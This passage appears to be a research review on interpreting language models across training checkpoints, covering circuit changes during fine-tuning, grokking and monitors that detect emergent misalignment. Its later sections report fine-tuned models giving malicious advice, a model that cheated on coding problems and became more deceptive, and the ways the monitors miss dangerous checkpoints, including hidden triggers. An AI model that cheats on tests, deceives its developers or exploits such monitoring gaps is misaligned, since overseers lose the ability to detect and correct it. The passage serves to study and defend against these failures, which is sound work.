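In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, early features often detected fragments of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans", while later ones detected broader categories, such as plural nouns for people. Accuracy on the grammar tests had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but important new features continued to appear up to the final checkpoint, at 286 billion. When the checkpoints were far apart, more of the crosscoder's features were never active and reconstruction was slightly worse. Bayazit and colleagues warn that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions.

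### The price of sharing

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, compared all three approaches on Pythia-160M. They fitted their dictionaries to weights instead of activations, using the matrix that turns the model's last activations into a score for each token. The matrix has one row per token, so the method needs no text. Every dictionary in the table has 8,192 features.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Features active per row | Parameters |
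|---|---|---|---|
| One shared by 32 checkpoints | 0.78 | 2.5% | 403 million |
| A separate SAE for each checkpoint | 0.73–0.82 | 11–14% | 12.6 million each |
| One SAE from the final checkpoint | 0.79 at that checkpoint | 13% | 12.6 million |

The SAE trained on the final checkpoint failed on early checkpoints. The separate SAEs fitted every checkpoint but used about five times as many features per row as the shared dictionary, which makes them harder to interpret. This may be partly because He and colleagues trained the shared dictionary for three times as many epochs. They also used a weaker sparsity penalty for the final-checkpoint SAE, so its density isn't directly comparable with the others.

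The shared dictionary has 32 times as many parameters as a single SAE, because it needs separate encoder and decoder weights for every checkpoint. Training 32 separate SAEs would involve just as many parameters in total, but they can be trained one at a time. The larger dictionary that He and colleagues used for their main analysis has 1.2 billion parameters, over seven times as many as the model itself. Compute also grows with the number of checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model takes about 6 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and comparing three takes 12 hours.

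A feature's history can also depend on which other checkpoints the dictionary covers. In Pythia-1B, He and colleagues classified 24 per cent of features as strong early and weaker later. When they fitted a new dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02 per cent. The original dictionary still gave 25 per cent when they looked only at its values from step 256 onwards, so the missing checkpoints alone don't explain the drop. For a fine-tuning run, a developer could fit the dictionary twice on different selections of checkpoints and rely only on the changes that appear both times.

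## How circuits form and change during fine-tuning

Features show what a network represents, but not how its parts combine to produce an answer. To study this, researchers use circuit analysis to identify the components that carry out a task and the connections between them. They repeat the analysis at each checkpoint and compare the results.

### Finding and comparing circuits

The search uses pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. A standard task is indirect object identification (IOI). The clean input is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Mary". In the corrupted input, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". To test a connection by activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the clean input but replaces the connection's activation with its value from the corrupted input. If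 this raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.9, the connection's importance is the increase, 0.7.

Even a small language model has tens of thousands of connections, so testing them one at a time is slow. Most studies of training use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates all the scores from a fixed number of passes through the network:

$$S(e) = \left|(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L\right|$$

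Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the connection's activations on the two inputs. The gradients measure how sensitive the loss is to the connection at $m$ points (usually five) between the inputs.

The researcher keeps the highest-scoring connections, corrupts the rest and checks that the model still behaves as before. The circuit's faithfulness is its performance divided by the full model's. If the full model's logit for "Mary" is 3.0 above its logit for "John", and the circuit's is 2.4 above, faithfulness is 80 per cent. A circuit can be faithful to a model that does the task badly, since it only has to match the model. But Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, warn that circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful.

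Suppose a circuit has 10 connections among 6 components at one checkpoint and the same numbers at the next, with 6 connections and 5 components in common. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared items by the number that appear in either circuit. It is 6/14 ≈ 0.43 for the connections and 5/7 ≈ 0.71 for the components. The change rate instead counts how many items enter or leave between neighbouring checkpoints. If these counts are $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and the first circuit has $N$ items, the rate is

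$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{nN}$$

In the example, four connections left the circuit and four entered, so the change rate is 8/10, or 80 per cent. For components it is 2/6, or 33 per cent. A connection that leaves and later returns counts twice, so the change rate can be high even if the first and last circuits are identical.

Circuit searches can also find different circuits when the model hasn't changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 searches for the same task in GPT-2 small, with different search settings. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. As with refitted SAEs, a developer should repeat the search at a single checkpoint before attributing a difference between circuits to training.

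### Learning arithmetic

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked how circuits changed during fine-tuning. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on five kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. The base model was poor at most of them. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, its accuracy was 18.3 per cent, which LoRA raised to as much as 80.5 per cent.

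The researchers found a circuit in the base model and at ten later checkpoints, always keeping the top 5 per cent of connections. Faithfulness was above 80 per cent on most tasks throughout. When they altered part of the data and repeated the search, the circuits of the base model and the fine-tuned model changed much less than those of a random network. This suggests the method detects learned structure even in a model that usually gets the answer wrong.

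The circuits changed less from one checkpoint to the next as accuracy rose. In the three tasks that Wang and colleagues present in most detail, connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Most of the connections added or removed were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The pattern was similar with full fine-tuning and in two larger models.

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reorganising connections. The ratio of change in connections to change in components is weak evidence for this, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does. Random errors in ranking the connections could therefore make them seem to change more than the components. The test with altered data measures some of this noise, but they don't subtract it from the change between checkpoints.

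It is also unclear how much overlap indicates that two circuits work the same way. One circuit for addition and subtraction and another for multiplication and division shared 51 of their 100 most important connections, even though the tasks are different.

### Heads that change while the algorithm stays

Tigges and colleagues tested which components belong to the circuit and what those components do. They studied pretraining, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and up to 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens.

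In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have worked out the algorithm for this task. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the last position, where it steers the attention of name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

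In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model kept doing the task well.

To see whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads. For example, if disabling everything that feeds the name movers lowers the model's preference for "Mary" by 2.0, and disabling only the heads that steer attention away from "John" lowers it by 1.4, those heads account for 70 per cent of the effect. The measured shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer. None changed sharply when individual heads changed roles.

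The measurements began only once every type of head had appeared, so they can't show whether the model used a different algorithm earlier. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks may allow several algorithms. Even in the simple task of choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, the circuit's components sometimes changed significantly late in training.

### Circuits for new facts

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied a process closer to fine-tuning by continuing to train four pretrained models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on invented biographies. At each checkpoint, they kept a fixed number of connections and calculated the entropy of those connections' shares of the total importance. The entropy is low when a few connections have most of the importance. For example, four connections with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while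 four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94.

Entropy fell quickly at first, then more slowly from epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium and epoch 1 in the other two models. Before the slowdown, the GPT-2 circuits gained heads that move information about the person to the position where the answer appears. The circuits had almost none of these heads at the start. After the slowdown, the connections changed little, but the circuits became much better at recalling the facts.

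To test whether the choice of connections mattered, Ou and colleagues used the connections from one checkpoint of GPT-2 small as the circuit at all the others. Before the slowdown, performance stayed flat whichever set they used. Later in training, sets from after the slowdown performed 54 per cent better on average than sets from before it. The new connections were therefore useful, not just a product of noisy rankings.

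### New mechanisms or adjusted ones

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of them. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count letters in strings, nearly always the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could keep counting a and add one.

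In a model that had learned to count a's and was then fine-tuned to count b's, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations. Retraining it to count a's took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had originally learned to count b's. The evidence that fine-tuning had added a wrapper, leaving the underlying computation intact, was clearest when the step size was one hundredth of that used in pretraining. When it was one tenth, fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation.

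Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that write children's stories. One kind of fine-tuning reduced the share of stories with a plot twist to 12 per cent, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 56 per cent in the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent in the control. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are rounded sixteenths, so each may come from only 16 stories. The loss is better evidence, since the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

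Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how larger models remember which of seven boxes holds which object. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, then used the same 72 heads as the circuit in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
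|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads scored almost zero, so the old circuit clearly survived. But it accounts for less than half of the improvement. Arithmetic training raised Goat's accuracy by 16 percentage points, while the accuracy of the 72 heads alone rose by only 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Copying activations into Llama-7B from either model's heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise its accuracy to the fine-tuned level.

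This supports the view that fine-tuning mostly strengthens an existing mechanism and adds more attention heads to it. But Prakash and colleagues analysed only attention heads and kept all the other layers intact, so their search would miss a new mechanism in those layers.

Newer work offers evidence both that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing mechanisms and that it creates new ones. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on IOI strengthened existing heads and turned others into copies of them, without introducing new mechanisms. Even heads that work against the correct answer became stronger. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) finds that base and instruction-tuned models share many of the connections most important to anchoring, where a number in the prompt sways a model's later estimate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic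 Interpretability* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that fine-tuning mainly makes shallow edits, which would help explain why further training can easily undo safety training. In contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that new specialised attention heads emerge in reasoning models during post-training.

Wang and colleagues object that the earlier studies used tasks the base model could already do. GPT-2 is about 98 per cent accurate on IOI before fine-tuning, so there is little need for a new circuit to form. The objection is fair, but their own evidence shows which connections rank highest, not what the components do. Tigges and colleagues showed that components can change while the algorithm stays the same. Running the base model's arithmetic circuit unchanged in the fine-tuned models, as Prakash and colleagues did on the boxes task, would show how much of the improvement comes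 from the old circuit.

Barez and colleagues describe induction heads that change during pretraining into heads that represent which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Because the new role develops from the old one, one could reasonably call the result either a new mechanism or an adjusted one.

### Grokking, where the inside changes first

A progress measure is a number calculated from a model's internals that changes smoothly as a mechanism forms, ideally before the model's behaviour changes. The clearest example comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns to generalise only much later.

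In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of all possible pairs and soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

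They found that the finished network represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles. It does this at five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and its score for a possible answer $c$ to $a + b$ is roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency. For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. For other answers, the cosines partly cancel out.

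They used this to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only these five frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when these frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network can do by memorisation alone.

| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
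| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit had been forming for about 8,000 epochs when test loss dropped. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed the memorised solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes a three-stage process in which weight decay removes frequencies the network doesn't need.

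Nobody could have calculated these measures during the first run, because they depend on five frequencies identified from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures can't predict when the sudden improvement will happen.

The result may also not carry over to large models for other reasons. The network learned one task with one circuit, and was trained on the same small data set thousands of times with strong weight decay. Language models learn many tasks at once and usually go through most of their pretraining text only about once. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the delay disappeared.

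Weaker versions of the effect occur in language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that models move from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of data. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), models with 35 to 130 million parameters mastered grammar questions sooner when the key phrase had appeared word for word in training. Barez and colleagues also cite research in which attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before grammar test scores improved.

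Fine-tuning resembles grokking more than pretraining does, because the data set is often small and training may repeat it several times. But that is still far fewer than 1,400 epochs, and the base model can often adapt an existing circuit instead of memorising first.

### What a claim about one head can cover

In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, head 6 in layer 4 copied the name for about 26 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, but name copying by one head or another lasted much longer. A claim about a particular head therefore needs new evidence at each checkpoint, while a claim about the algorithm is more likely to stay true.

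Head numbers don't correspond between pretraining runs that start from different random seeds, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable at the start and chance largely decides which one takes on which role. According to Barez and colleagues, abilities and representations generally develop at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differ substantially.

Even a description of the algorithm can be too specific. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different architectures learn different numbers of frequencies and that changing the training settings can produce different circuits, but argues that these circuits share a more abstract algorithm. A progress measure based on one network's frequencies, such as 14 and 35, would fail on a network that used others, even if both networks added numbers in essentially the same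 way.

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model are easier to compare because each head begins with the same role in every run, though the roles may diverge during training. McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs started from the same pretrained weights but generalised very differently, so they can't all have processed the test sentences in the same way.

A developer can deal with this by testing every head for the function of interest at each checkpoint, rather than tracking one head by its number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) offers a way to make this search more reliable by finding a separate circuit for each input and keeping only the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits. If a head appears in 90 of 100 circuits in the base model and in 10 after fine-tuning, it has probably lost its role. If a head appears in about 40 at both checkpoints, a developer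 who compared only one circuit from each could see it appear or disappear by chance.

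## Detecting unwanted behaviour before the run ends

Circuit analysis requires choosing a task in advance, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the training data. A developer could look for such changes by generating and grading answers to test questions at every checkpoint, but this is slow and expensive, so several research groups have tried to detect them from the model's activations.

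### Emergent misalignment as a test case

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Other narrow data can also cause this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

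Under the definition in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the behaviour must appear on prompts outside the subject of the training data, its content must also lie outside that subject, and it can't simply be a loss of ability. This excludes a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice, and a model that has started to produce nonsense.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in those with over 200 billion parameters. Other researchers have produced it in much smaller models, so the share of models affected must depend partly on the data and training settings. The same paper found that models learned their task before they became misaligned, so for part of the run a checkpoint can be both useful and safe. An alarm could alert the developer when that period ends.

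### Seven directions and an alarm

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built an alarm that works during training. It uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each instruction with the same 30 questions. They then recorded the base model's activations at the last token before the answer begins, which gave 150 vectors from prompts that encourage the trait and 150 from prompts that discourage it. As usual, the direction $d_t$ for trait $t$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one.

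Every 10 training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, such as a question about how neural networks learn or a lonely user's request for advice. They average the activations and measure how far the average has moved along each direction since step 0:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \frac{(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}) \cdot d_t}{\|\bar h^{(0)}\|}$$

Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (4, 3) in the base model and (4, 2) at a later checkpoint. If the harmlessness direction is (0.6, 0.8), the average has moved by −0.8 along it. Dividing by the length of the base average, which is 5, gives −0.16. The division makes shifts comparable across models, because their activations differ in size by a factor of up to about 80.

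The seven numbers go into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate forest for each model, using earlier runs in which they had measured the rate of misaligned answers. If the predicted rate for a new checkpoint is above 6 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm.

To measure the actual rate, they asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers, leaving out refusals, code and incoherent text. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of the remaining answers were misaligned, which means at least five if all 72 count. The label is noisy near the threshold, since a checkpoint with a true rate of 4 per cent would give five or more misaligned answers about one time in six.

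### What the monitor caught and missed

Nghiem and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples at a time. They fitted the monitors on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture that included some harmful requests, and ordinary school mathematics. They then tested the monitors on risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations. With three random seeds for each model and dataset, there were 36 test runs with 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

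The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 safe ones. The table compares it with monitors that use other information.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait directions, linear model | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One direction for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
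| Seven directions that capture most of the drift in earlier runs | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Features of a small SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Training loss is a poor detector, as expected, since a model can learn harmful answers as smoothly as harmless ones. The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because this one had only 256 features for activations of about 4,000 numbers and trained for a few seconds on a small sample.

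The choice of directions matters. Seven directions for unrelated properties such as humour and formality missed 36.9 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random ones missed 43.9 per cent. The monitor doesn't need seven directions, since honesty alone missed only 2.8 per cent. Harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 29 per cent, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. A direction's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work, and a fall along "honesty" doesn't establish that the model has become less honest.

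The test data also resembled the data used for fitting. All 217 dangerous checkpoints came from the financial advice and misinformation data. The misinformation included medical misinformation, and the monitors had already been fitted to bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical data out of the fitting and tested on it instead, the monitors missed 85 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

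This may have more to do with having too few dangerous examples than with their subject. In another test, the researchers removed all the harmful advice from the monitors' training data but added stories that recommend reckless sports, which had made all four models misaligned. The monitors then missed 7.6 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Without the sports stories they missed 68 per cent, because three of the four models had almost no dangerous checkpoints left for the monitors to learn from. A developer who wants to use these monitors therefore first has to make the model misaligned on purpose several times.

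### Timing, base rates and repeated checkpoints

Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised its alarm before the first dangerous checkpoint in four, at that checkpoint in 16, and late in four. Its average lead was 0.4 training steps. This is to be expected, because the random forest learns to estimate the current rate of misaligned answers. Training it to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps later could give an early warning, although the activations may not contain enough information for that.

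The monitor takes less compute than testing a checkpoint's behaviour. It only has to process 115 short prompts, while the behavioural test requires 72 answers of up to 600 tokens each and two calls to the grading model per answer.

Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. In the test, 213 of 218 alarms were correct, or 98 per cent. If only 1 checkpoint in 100 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the share of correct alarms would be

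$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.982}{0.01 \times 0.982 + 0.99 \times 0.020} \approx 0.33$$

About two thirds of the alarms would then be false, compared with about 96 per cent for the monitor based on one "evil" direction. A monitor whose alarms are correct a third of the time can still be useful if an alarm only triggers the full behavioural test, because the developer would run that test on about 3 per cent of checkpoints instead of all of them.

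The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because neighbouring checkpoints in a run have almost the same weights, so the 468 checkpoints amount to far fewer independent observations. Nghiem and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 4.4 per cent for false alarms. If 1 checkpoint in 100 is dangerous, the share of alarms that are correct could be from about 18 to 71 per cent. Both ranges are probably too narrow, since the 36 runs come from only 12 combinations of model and dataset. Waiting for two alarms in a row would help less than it seems to, because whatever causes a false alarm at one step will often still be present at the next.

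All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous. None occurred in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but those runs all used the number sequences, which hardly changed the activations. Even without that problem, 12 runs without a false alarm would be too few to rule out a false alarm in about one in five harmless runs.

### Harmless training that moves the same way

A harder test is harmless fine-tuning that changes the model a lot. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt behind the reckless sports stories. They then trained each model on one of the two sets and used the original monitors, which had not been exposed to either set.

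The reckless stories led to misaligned answers in 7.4 to 26.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, while the safe stories did so in less than 1 per cent. In Llama, the safe stories moved the seven numbers 72 per cent as far as the reckless ones did, but the monitor predicted a rate of misaligned answers only 21 per cent as high. The pattern across the seven traits must therefore contain information that the size of the movement lacks. Overall, the monitors missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9 per cent of safe ones. For Qwen, they missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

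The size of the drift is a simpler measure, but it can miss large differences in how often models give misaligned answers. Most runs move in much the same direction. A single combination of the seven traits, mainly less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounts for 78.6 per cent of the variation between the runs used for fitting. In Llama and Gemma, even training on school mathematics moved the activations this way, though not as far. Yet two Llama runs that had moved equally far along this combination gave misaligned answers at rates of 4.0 and 29.2 per cent.

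### Changes that require a new calibration

The drift in activations grew for about 60 steps with LoRA, but reached its final size by step 10 with full fine-tuning. Monitors fitted on LoRA runs missed 21.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints in fully fine-tuned versions of the same models. They still tended to score dangerous checkpoints higher than safe ones (AUC 0.93), but the scores were too low for the 6 per cent threshold. Choosing the threshold afterwards would have reduced the misses to 8.9 per cent, but a developer can't do that during a first run.

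Long runs cause false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues trained the models for 626 steps on harmless instructions, and an alarm based only on movement along the main direction flagged about 69 per cent of the checkpoints. When they added the step number and the average speed of movement to the alarm, and a long harmless run to its calibration data, it raised almost no false alarms and caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice.

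Monitors transfer less predictably to other models. Those fitted on the four smaller models worked well on Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but on a Qwen model of the same size the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. When it was fitted on that model's own runs, it missed 16.4 per cent of them.

Drift is also the wrong quantity to measure if the model is already misaligned when fine-tuning begins. The original monitor never raised an alarm in this case, at any threshold, and refitting it did not make it reliable. A behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger could also go undetected, because the average activations may hardly change if none of the 115 neutral prompts contains the trigger. Nghiem and colleagues did not test such backdoors or reinforcement learning.

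### Persona vectors and persona features

The "evil" direction in the comparison is a persona vector, a type of direction that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they compared a model's activations under prompts to show a trait with its activations under prompts to suppress it. The resulting vectors predicted how fine-tuning would change the model's personality. The "evil" vector differs from the seven trait directions mainly in which tokens the activations come from. To build it, Nghiem and colleagues had each model write 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers, kept the coherent pairs that clearly showed the difference, and averaged the activations over the answer tokens. The trait directions use only the activations at the last token before an answer.

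With a linear model, the "evil" vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but raised many false alarms. A random forest cut false alarms from 25.5 to 8.4 per cent but raised misses to 14.7 per cent. This comparison used a reconstruction of the method with one trait, so several persona vectors together might do better.

A projection onto a persona vector, like a successful probe, shows only an association, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses. Chen and colleagues also tested for causation and found that adding the vector strengthened the trait and subtracting it weakened the trait.

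Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified the traits after fine-tuning instead of choosing them beforehand. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining text and then froze it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice and ran 44 test prompts through both the original and fine-tuned models. From the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most, they selected those that made the original model misaligned when amplified, and ended with ten.

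The strongest of the ten features was named the "toxic persona" feature because it was active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters. Turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their harmful answers. The change in this one feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm.

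Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious personas because they make that advice more probable, and the model also takes on their other behaviour. Models trained by reinforcement learning to give wrong answers sometimes mentioned such a persona, for example a "bad boy", in their written reasoning, which a developer could find by reading, without an SAE.

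A developer also learns more about how a model misbehaves from knowing its persona than from a single misalignment rate. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase falsehoods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* likewise finds that fine-tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways.

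Some features that rise after fine-tuning reflect only the subject of the data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore applies the earlier placebo comparison to every feature at once, using a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field.

### Whether features move before behaviour

The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active in models that still passed the behavioural test. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 good and bad examples. When 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the feature was clearly more active, but the model still scored 0 per cent on misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice, and 75 per cent for insecure code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model had become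 more deceptive but scored 0 per cent on the same test.

These results compare finished models trained on different data, so they don't show that the feature rises before the behaviour within a run. Showing that would require measuring both at every checkpoint. The closest evidence comes from the trait directions, which in most runs crossed the threshold at the same checkpoint as the behaviour.

An internal measure can also seem to change before behaviour does only because it is more sensitive. A feature's average activation can rise by any small amount, whereas each answer is scored as either misaligned or not. If the true rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.1 per cent, a test with 1,000 answers would still find no misaligned answers more than a third of the time. Sensitivity is useful for early warning, but a fair comparison of timing would need many more answers per checkpoint.

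Wang and colleagues also asked whether their method could find a problem nobody had anticipated. They ranked the features using only texts from the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that elicit misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. Someone reading those 100 might have noticed these four, but they would still need to know what harm to look for before they could test which features cause it.

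*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tries to predict misalignment even earlier, from activations measured before fine-tuning. It runs the evaluation prompts through the original model and projects the activations onto 150 random directions. A linear model that sets unhelpful weights to zero then learns to predict each prompt's alignment score after fine-tuning. These predictions could help a developer choose which prompts to use at each checkpoint, since some draw out far more misaligned answers than others. The method addresses a narrower problem than the other monitors because it predicts which prompts will reveal misalignment when a model is fine-tuned on data like the data already studied. With 150 directions and a short list of prompts, some directions would fit the scores by chance, so the predictions need testing on prompts left out of the fit.

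### Models that describe their own changes

A developer can train the model to report how it has changed instead of reading its activations from outside. This requires an introspection adapter, a small set of added weights that researchers train on many fine-tuned versions of one base model and then attach to a new fine-tuned version. Earlier adapters learned from models with deliberately implanted behaviours. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies unintended side effects, which developers are more likely to face.

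The study tested 213 fine-tuned models from the public library Hugging Face on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime. A grading model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The adapter learns to report how fine-tuning changed these scores. For example, if the average for cybercrime rises from 1.8 in the base model to 2.6 after fine-tuning, the correct report is that the model has become riskier in that category.

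In a LoRA model, each adapted layer adds an update $\Delta h$ to the original output $W_0x$. A standard introspection adapter adds a further term calculated from the layer's input $x$, so within that layer it can't process $\Delta h$ separately. The new design replaces both additions with

$$B\,\big[A_1\,\mathrm{LN}(W_0x)\,;\; A_2\,\mathrm{LN}(\Delta h)\big]$$

where LN puts each list of numbers on a common scale, the semicolon joins two lists, and $A_1$, $A_2$ and $B$ are trained matrices. The adapter therefore receives the original output and the fine-tuning update as separate inputs.

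The adapters also worked on models and safety categories absent from their training data, and the new design did better on average than the standard one. Activation patching showed that the judgement of "safer" or "riskier" depended mainly on the output of the original weights in late layers, though the new design relied more on the update than the standard one did. A model's answer could therefore partly reflect a general expectation about fine-tuned models. A developer can test this by attaching the adapter to the unchanged base model, which should report no shift.

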